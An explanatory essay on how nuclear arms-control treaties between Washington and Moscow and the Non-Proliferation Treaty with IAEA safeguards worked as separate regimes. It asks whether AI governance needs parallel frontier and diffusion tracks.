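# Nuclear arms control and nonproliferation as separate regimes, and whether AI governance needs both

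## Two nuclear problems and the AI question modelled on them

Nuclear weapons have posed two separate problems for governments. Some states with large arsenals keep expanding or improving them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War. Other states have no nuclear weapons but might build their first. Specialists call the first problem vertical proliferation and the second horizontal proliferation.

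Governments wrote different rules for each problem. Treaties between Washington and Moscow capped or cut the nuclear weapons the two already had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968, kept most other states from getting nuclear weapons, with the help of inspections and export rules. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since asked whether AI needs a similar division.

### Vertical and horizontal proliferation

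Definitions of vertical proliferation vary somewhat. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, defines it as the improvement of existing stockpiles, while an article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs uses the term for a build-up by the leading nuclear states. It makes sense to count both, since a rival will worry about more warheads and about more accurate ones. Smaller nuclear states also proliferate vertically. North Korea keeps enlarging its small arsenal, and Richard Haass argued in Project Syndicate that the threat from that arsenal feeds public pressure in South Korea for a bomb of its own. In that case, vertical proliferation in one country encourages horizontal proliferation in its neighbour.

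Still, the number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, while the number of states that own them has hardly changed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, puts the world's stockpile at a high of 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and roughly 12,000 now. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2021), a former American ambassador for nonproliferation, recalls that forecasters in the 1960s thought 20 to 25 states could soon have the bomb. He counted nine, the same number as thirty years earlier, with South Africa gone from the list and North Korea added.

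### A balance and a threshold

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The limit mattered because it was the same for both sides, not because 1,550 was a critical threshold. A shared limit of 2,000 or 1,000 would have changed how destructive a war could be, but it would not have given either side an advantage. If one side had built up to 3,100 while the other stayed at 1,550, the side that built nothing would have been worse off because its rival would have had twice as many warheads.

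A goal of this sort is a balance between the parties' forces, so it shifts whenever either of them builds. Several features of New START make sense only as ways to keep such a balance. The treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead, whatever it could carry, which is a poor measure of destructive power but a tolerable one if both sides use it. It also limited empty launchers so that neither country could suddenly break out of the limits, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *The Aftermath*. The American aim in signing, according to *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, was a more stable relationship with Russia at much lower numbers of weapons, an aim that did not include abolition.

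The material needed for a first bomb is measured in kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency's glossary, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

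Eight kilograms of plutonium would add about one warhead to an arsenal of 1,550, an increase of less than a tenth of one per cent that rivals would have little reason to notice. In a country without nuclear weapons, the same amount could make it a nuclear power, whether its neighbours have no warheads or a thousand. The goal of keeping a state below that level sets an absolute threshold, because it is defined by a fixed capability and does not depend on other states' forces.

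The IAEA calls the threshold approximate. It includes an allowance for material lost during processing, so the bomb itself may contain less, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that keeps a chain reaction going. The threshold inspectors use does not depend on a state's rivals, but the state's reasons for wanting to cross it usually do, much as the motives for an arms race do. Scheinman finds that security fears best explain the known cases. Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars against their neighbours, and India wanted a counterweight to China.

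The two regimes have different targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) also describes them as separate tools of American national security policy, with different partners and mechanisms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* outlines the treaty's main terms.

| | Arsenal limits | Nonproliferation regime |
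|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | All but four of the world's states, five of them as recognised nuclear powers |
| Object limited | Long-range warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers that already exist | The making, acquisition or transfer of a first weapon, and the diversion of nuclear material towards one |
| Means of checking | Inspections of each other's bases, exchanges of data, and each side's own satellites | IAEA inspection and accounting (safeguards), with export controls among supplier states |
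| What each side gets in return | The same limit on the rival, and regular information about its forces | States without the bomb get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks; states with it get fewer new nuclear powers |

The two bargains in the last row differ in what the parties exchange. Each party to an arsenal treaty gives up what it asks the other to give up, whereas most NPT members renounce a weapon that five members keep, and the five owe them something else in return. Anyone who copies the nonproliferation regime for another technology also copies that inequality, and has to offer something to the states that accept the restrictions.

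Only the nonproliferation regime is working at the moment. New START ran out on 5 February 2026, which left American and Russian stockpiles without limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026). By late November the two countries had not agreed on a successor that would include China (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing proliferation, but they set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always refused three-way reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, which is purely an argument about relative balance. The NPT remains in force, so one regime can evidently lapse without the other collapsing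 within the year, though nine months is a short test.

### The AI counterpart

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. This definition is relative, like a lead in an arms race, and the frontier moves when somebody trains a better system. A rival definition, from Markus Anderljung and colleagues in 2023, is closer to a threshold. It covers highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety, and Hatz (2025) adopts their wording in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Under this definition, a model could still count as frontier AI after better ones had overtaken it. Much confusion about what an AI treaty should limit probably comes from using the same term for both.

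Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. People who come to AI from the nuclear field are interested in compute because advanced chips are physical objects made by only a few firms, so governments might control them roughly as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Girish Sastry and colleagues, the main proponents of this approach in Hatz's survey, concede that the comparison has limits, because chips give off no radiation and are therefore harder to detect.

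An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Nuclear technology has no direct parallel, as Sastry and colleagues also note. A state that hands over a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, whereas a developer that releases weights still has them, and so does everyone who made a copy. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability to more actors after it first appears at the frontier. It can happen through published weights, through theft, or when a later developer reaches the same capability independently.

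With these terms, the nuclear division carries over to AI fairly easily, at least on paper. Leading states and companies that keep advancing their systems while watching one another resemble the owners of large arsenals. A government, criminal group or individual that gains access to a dangerous capability for the first time resembles a state with its first bomb. The question is whether separate rules should govern the two. A frontier track would consist of rules among the leading AI powers on how far and how fast they push the most capable systems. A diffusion track would consist of rules that keep dangerous capabilities from other states, groups or individuals. A two-track structure has both, with different parties and tools for each.

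The two problems are harder to separate in AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a first bomb does not depend on how many warheads the United States has, but the AI capabilities that can spread depend on what the leaders have already built, because a capability has to exist before anyone can copy or steal it. A limit on the frontier therefore also limits diffusion, with some delay. States also have no agreed AI counterpart to the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium, so a diffusion track would first need somebody to decide which abilities are equivalent to a bomb.

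Governments have begun to discuss the subject in vague terms. According to the Korea Times, Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The newspaper did not report whom the guardrails would bind.

### How far the comparison reaches

The nuclear comparison is common in writing on AI governance. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She found 43, after excluding those that mention the analogy without engaging with any nuclear case or theory. Because she searched for nuclear terms, the count does not measure what share of all AI governance research uses the comparison. It does show a substantial literature, and Hatz judges nuclear models to be dominant in proposals about global catastrophic risk and international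 security.

The works fall into four areas. Some look back to the 1940s, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and governments had no rules for it. These works often discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues blame its failure on Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject AI proposals that raise the same suspicion.

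Eoghan Stafford and colleagues studied strategy between rival powers by modelling a technology race that combines the dangers of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. They found that the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner.

The third area consists of proposals for international bodies, many of them versions of an "IAEA for AI", an idea that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. The remaining works concern domestic safety regulation and draw lessons from nuclear power stations rather than nuclear weapons. The question of whether AI needs one regime or two falls in the middle of this range, under strategy and international agreements.

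Critics of the comparison object that the technologies are too different. AI has uses across the economy, while a warhead is a weapon. AI is largely software, which is hard to inspect. Private firms lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear research early on. No event in AI has united opinion about the danger as Hiroshima did in 1945.

Hatz accepts these differences but does not think they settle the matter, since much of the work she reviewed does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. Nuclear history also provides warnings, and the differences help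 here, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also makes drastic ideas easier to discuss, because serious people in the 1940s proposed that nations surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation.

This is a good defence of the analogy as a way of thinking, but it gives less support to a proposal that copies a nuclear institution outright. A plan to control chips as suppliers control enriched uranium needs chips to be like uranium in the ways that matter, which are that few can make them, inspectors can find them, and nobody can do much harm without them. Toby Ord, one of the writers in the review, also cautions, about every use of the comparison, that we cannot rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

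There are three competing positions on whether AI needs separate rules for the leading powers and for everyone else. The first is the two-track approach, in which the leading AI powers restrain one another at the frontier, by agreement or by threat, and keep dangerous capabilities out of other hands. The second would limit the frontier but accept that capabilities will spread, and would use the time before each one becomes widely available to prepare defences against it. The third would hold every country and company to the same limit, on the view that a sufficiently dangerous system threatens everyone no matter who builds it.

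## How treaties limited the American and Soviet arsenals

Between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed six main agreements limiting the weapons they aimed at each other. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) dealt with "strategic" weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the other country's homeland. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty dealt with intermediate-range weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. Negotiators kept changing what they counted, mostly because earlier agreements had left something important uncounted and it had grown.

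| Agreement | What it counted | Ceilings | Means of checking | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines | US: 1,054 silos, up to 710 submarine tubes. USSR: 1,618 silos, up to 950 tubes | Satellites | Bombers, mobile missiles, warheads per missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile-defence sites and interceptors | Two sites of 100 interceptors each, cut to one site in 1974 | Satellites | The number of early-warning radars |
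| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | Missile launchers and bombers | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250, of which 1,320 with multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | Satellites and an agreed list of forces | Missiles in storage, one disputed Soviet bomber |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero | Inspectors on site, as well as satellites | The same kinds of missile on ships and aircraft |
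| START I, 1991 | Launchers, bombers and the warheads assigned to each type | 1,600 launchers and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications, flight-test data | Warheads in storage, most bombs on bombers |
| New START, in force 2011 | Warheads actually on missiles, plus one for each bomber | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers including empty ones | 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, notifications | Warheads in storage, short-range weapons |

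### A freeze on launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can fly from one country to the other. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, each side could add launch tubes on submarines only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. Silos and tubes together came to 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States, so the Soviet Union kept over a third more.

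Washington accepted the difference because it was ahead in areas the agreement did not count. It had far more long-range bombers and had begun to put several warheads on each missile. It also had no plans to build more silos, while the Soviet Union was still building them. In briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American officials described the choice as one between a Soviet lead that stopped growing and one that kept growing.

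The freeze was meant to last five years while the two governments negotiated a better agreement, and it left several disputes unsettled. The Americans wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which would be hard to count by satellite. The Soviets refused, arguing that neither country had any. The delegations also could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", as the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) shows, so the Americans announced their own definition and hoped Moscow would respect it. The Soviets claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs, and the Americans rejected the claim. The question of how to count allies is still unsettled half a century later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* reproduces the Soviet claim and the American rejection alongside the treaty.

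### Why missile defences needed a limit

The ABM Treaty restricted weapons that only shoot down other weapons, which strikes many people as perverse. The usual argument for it is that a country that had struck first could use its defences to stop the other side's weakened retaliation.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 700 of the other's before they could be launched, leaving 300 for retaliation. Suppose also that each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target. The table shows how many warheads would land on a country in each case.

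| | No defence | 100 interceptors | 600 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival strikes first with all 1,000 warheads | 1,000 | 950 | 700 |
| The country strikes first, and the rival retaliates with its remaining 300 | 300 | 250 | 75 |

With 600 interceptors, the country can fire two at each of the 300 retaliating warheads. One warhead in four gets past both, so 75 land. Against a full attack, the same interceptors can cover only 600 of the 1,000 warheads and stop half of those, so 700 land. The defence therefore protects a country much better if it attacks first than if it waits.

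Without a defence, neither government has much reason to start a war, because 300 nuclear explosions would wreck any country. Seventy-five explosions would also be a catastrophe, and no leader would choose that in calm times. But a leader convinced that war was coming anyway would be choosing between 75 explosions and 700. The rival could make the same calculation and would then have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons.

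The rival could also build more. To land 300 warheads in retaliation against 600 interceptors, it would need 600 warheads to survive the first strike, and so an arsenal of 2,000 instead of 1,000. A ceiling on missiles would not last long if defences were unlimited, since each new interceptor would give the other side a reason to break it. Specialists use the term strategic stability for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons in peacetime. The 1972 agreements tried to preserve both conditions.

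According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that together they could not protect a whole region. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The two governments legally tied the treaty to their agreement on offensive weapons. Both entered into force on the same day, and the American delegation warned that failing to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

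Critics in the United States never accepted this reasoning. They thought it wrong for a government to deliberately leave its own people undefended, and they pointed out that a modest defence could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power. The worked example also assumes that interceptors hit half their targets, which nobody had demonstrated against a real attack. Still, the possibility that a rival's defence might work is enough to make a cautious planner start building more weapons.

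### From launchers to warheads

SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them. A silo holds one missile, but by 1972 one missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. According to American briefing notes, they were expected to increase the number of warheads on Minuteman, the country's main land-based missile, from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding silos. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs within a few years.

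Missiles with multiple warheads undid some of the good that the ABM Treaty had done. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, a country with 100 single-warhead missiles can destroy only 50 of its rival's silos, and doing so uses up its whole force. With ten warheads on each missile, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. A freeze on launchers therefore did not stop first strikes from becoming more attractive. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple-warhead missiles.

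The gap between launcher and warhead counts persists in modern forces. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 40 of Russia's old SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each. Under SALT I, these would have counted as 40 launchers, but American planners have to account for 400 warheads.

SALT II began to limit multiple warheads. When Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in 1974, they agreed to equal ceilings, partly because the American Senate had demanded equality after SALT I. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, with no more than 1,320 carrying multiple warheads, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Satellites cannot see inside a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Jimmy Carter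 signed the final treaty in 1979 but asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still roughly kept to it until 1986.

The INF Treaty avoided the counting problem by setting the limit at zero. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy every ground-launched missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. A limit of zero is easier to check than any other, since finding one banned missile proves a violation. Zero is also a fixed limit, which makes INF the one arsenal treaty that somewhat resembles a nonproliferation rule.

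START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cap strategic warheads. It assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, so every SS-18 counted as ten even if Russia had loaded fewer. It also cut the Soviet SS-18 force in half, from 308 to 154. New START instead counted the warheads each missile actually carried, so each side could meet the limit by removing warheads from missiles it wanted to keep. It still used a standard number for bombers, which is why estimates of deployed forces run above its limit of 1,550. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* puts Russia's total at around 1,718, a count that includes weapons stored at bomber bases.

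The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), credits arms control with enormous cuts in both stockpiles. The timing supports this only in part. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before SALT I, and the Soviet one kept growing until 1986, through 14 years of SALT limits. The steep cuts came after 1987, when the treaties were stronger but the Cold War was also ending. The treaties were not the original motive for the cuts, but they probably made them quicker and harder to reverse, since each government could see that the other was cutting too.

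### Checking a rival's count

The earliest treaties relied on satellites rather than visiting inspectors to check compliance. Diplomats called the satellites "national technical means" to avoid discussing spying in public. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own weapons. Neither side had to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it. A joint commission met privately to deal with suspected violations.

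Satellite monitoring could work even against a government determined to cheat. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty.

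Satellites could not count warheads, however, or show whether a factory was making banned missiles. With the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its missile bases for the first time. American inspectors compared declared numbers with what they found and watched the missiles being crushed or blown up. For 13 years they also kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

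New START combined all these methods, and a check went roughly as follows:

1. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identifying number for each missile and bomber.
2. Whenever it moved, converted or destroyed one, it sent a notification within days. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 of these.
3. Satellites watched the bases for anything that did not fit the list.
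4. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors arrived at short notice and named a site. Ten of the visits could go to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage sites.
5. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, the hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

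The visits were few, but neither host knew in advance which missile the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random checks a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88 per cent chance over two years. Cheating on one missile in a hundred would probably go unnoticed for years, but in a force of 400 missiles it would add only four warheads, which would not affect the balance.

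Verification of an arsenal treaty can be approximate because inspectors only need to catch a violation before it grows large enough to matter. When each side has more than a thousand warheads, that leaves a wide margin for error. IAEA inspectors have a much smaller margin because their threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms.

### How the treaties ended

Each of the last three treaties to collapse did so for several reasons, one of which was a country outside the treaty.

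George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He argued that the treaty stopped America from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles that had never taken effect. The feared race in offensive weapons did not follow at once. Both countries kept cutting their arsenals for another decade, perhaps because the American defence was too small to stop a Russian retaliation, as in the middle column of the table above.

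The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia replied that the missile's range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Even a total ban required the two sides to agree on which missiles it covered. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build hundreds of missiles of the type the treaty banned.

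New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States was helping Ukraine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Data exchanges ended too, though both governments said they still observed the limits. Until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, each side relied on satellites and the other's word to judge compliance.

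### Three nuclear powers without a treaty

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down and asked for a better treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a two-party treaty was "simply inappropriate in 2026", given China's build-up and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START had never covered. Fox News reported his remarks in *No limits, no inspections* (2026), along with Russia's answer that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. The Soviet delegation had made the same complaint in 1972.

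The American case rests on real growth in China's arsenal, which the Los Angeles Times reports has gone from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. Analysts expect about 1,000 by 2030. If the United States limits itself to Russia's level, it has no additional warheads to counter China's. But adding China to a treaty creates a problem that a two-power treaty does not have. If the United States wants a force equal to Russia's and China's combined, and Russia wants a force equal to America's, the American force must exceed Russia's by the size of China's. Both demands can therefore be met only if China has no nuclear weapons.

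The same reasoning helps explain Beijing's refusal. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not constrain China for years, while a freeze at present numbers would lock in its inferiority to the United States, whose stockpile of about 3,700 is roughly six times as large. China has traditionally said it will discuss limits only after the other two have made deep cuts. There are faint signs that this position might soften. Xi Jinping did not repeat the condition before the Shenzhen summit in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump claimed that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, but he was paraphrasing in a television interview, so this is weak evidence of a Chinese offer.

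Informal restraint has fared little better. In the days after New START expired, reports described an understanding between Washington and Moscow to avoid drastic steps for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, promptly said that he could hardly imagine an informal extension, but Russia promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in new proposals. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that by late September Peskov was saying talks should have begun "yesterday".

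The American armed forces have prepared to put more weapons on the missiles they already have. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the Navy was loading more missiles onto some submarines. According to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, the Air Force said it could, if ordered, add warheads to its Minuteman missiles and return all its B-52 bombers to nuclear duty. The newspaper also reported that the Navy could reopen four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, which would allow 56 more missiles with up to eight warheads each, for a maximum of 448.

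The United States could exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads without building new ones, since it has about 1,930 in reserve (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper also reported that both countries' stockpiles stayed fairly stable in 2025, the treaty's last full year. It is hard for outsiders to know whether either country has since gone far beyond the limit, because the inspections and data exchanges that would have shown it have ended.

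The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT met in New York in October, and that American officials have talked quietly with China about its arsenal and about a 2020 explosion that Washington believes was a nuclear test. Even after the Shenzhen summit, negotiations had not begun by December. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, proposes that the five powers freeze their forces first.

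A smaller step seems more likely. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, and perhaps later a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept that number because it is unlikely to reach it even with every launcher loaded. For the same reason, the ceiling would do little to restrain China, and nobody would check compliance.

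### What the treaties depended on

All six treaties had only two parties at signing. This made bargaining simpler than it would have been with a third power, and each government knew whom to blame for a violation. Silos and submarines are large and take months or years to build, so satellites passing over regularly would detect the work in time. Verifying limits on smaller items such as warheads required inspectors, which the agreements did not include for the first 15 years.

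Rough parity seems to have been close to a requirement for agreement. Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in 1964, when the Soviet Union was far behind, and Moscow refused because the freeze would have kept it behind. It began to bargain seriously once it had caught up. China's position today resembles the Soviet position of 1964, which suggests that Beijing may be more willing to negotiate when its arsenal is larger. Parity did not have to be exact, though. SALT I balanced a Soviet lead in launchers against an American lead in bombers and warheads, and under the INF Treaty the Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans to reach the same limit.

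A shared fear of nuclear war also led the two countries to sign treaties despite their rivalry. Nixon flew to Moscow to sign SALT I two weeks after he ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. But fear alone is not enough to sustain arms control. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the 1985 declaration in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the United States broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability.

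None of the six agreements set out to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty came closest, since it forbade the parties to transfer missile defences to other states, but that rule protected the balance between the two of them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had strategic weapons on their soil. START I had no means of dealing with new nuclear states, so the negotiators relied on the NPT. START I could go ahead only after the three countries promised, in a protocol, to join the NPT without nuclear weapons.

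## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty and supplier controls restrained other states

The NPT took effect in 1970, more than twenty years before Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join it. It has only eleven articles, which get most of their force from outside the treaty, through IAEA inspections, agreements among the countries that export nuclear equipment, and the pressure that Washington and Moscow put on their own allies.

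### What the members promised

Under Article I of the treaty, the recognised nuclear powers may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state that has none to build them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts, and a device built for that purpose could also destroy a city.

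Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. India tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991. The fixed date stops a state from gaining a privileged place in the treaty by building a bomb, but it also makes the inequality almost impossible to change, because an amendment needs the consent of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board.

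In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share technology, and Article VI promises disarmament talks. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, finds that interest in peaceful nuclear technology brought several states into the treaty in its early years. States without the bomb also gain from one another's restraint. When the United Nations asked governments in 1962 why they might accept such a treaty, their answers suggested that reciprocity was a strong motive. Kaplow (2014) builds a theory of compliance on the same idea, arguing that the more a state's benefits depend on whether others comply, the more the regime's track record will influence its own decision to comply.

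Article IV also creates the treaty's most awkward problem, because it lets a member build a uranium enrichment plant if it declares the plant and uses it for peaceful purposes. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 5 per cent for a power station can enrich it to about 90 per cent for a bomb. A member can therefore come close to a weapon without breaking Article II, a position that specialists call nuclear latency.

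A member state can also leave the treaty. Article X allows it to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced its departure again in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. Gibbons wants the great powers to agree on a stronger response to withdrawal, since otherwise a state can collect civilian technology as a member and then leave and use it for weapons.

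The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995, after an enormous American lobbying campaign, its members extended it indefinitely rather than for further fixed periods. This weakened the bargaining position of states without nuclear weapons, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

### Counting plutonium

Article III of the treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, wherever it is. Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. They need to find the loss early enough for other governments to respond, so the IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

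| Material | Significant quantity | Aim for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Used fuel gets a longer deadline because it is intensely radioactive, and a state would need a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium cannot fuel a bomb until someone enriches it much further.

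The basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a small plant makes fuel containing plutonium, and inspectors check its books after a month.

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stock measured at the start | 40 kg |
| Deliveries received | + 25 kg |
| Fuel shipped out | − 30 kg |
| Stock that should remain | 35 kg |
| Stock the inspectors measure | 27 kg |
| Missing | 8 kg |

A gap in a plutonium inventory might come from theft or from measuring error, since plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect. If the measuring error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, inspectors might investigate any measured loss above 3.3 kilograms. They would then raise a false alarm about one time in twenty and catch a real loss of 8 kilograms about 99 per cent of the time.

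The method works much less well at a large plant. A commercial reprocessing plant can extract 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. A measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors are looking for. A yearly stocktaking would detect the loss of 8 kilograms about 6 per cent of the time, barely above the false alarm rate, which is again 5 per cent. Monthly stocktaking would detect it about a third of the time. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, tamper-proof seals and instruments that run continuously.

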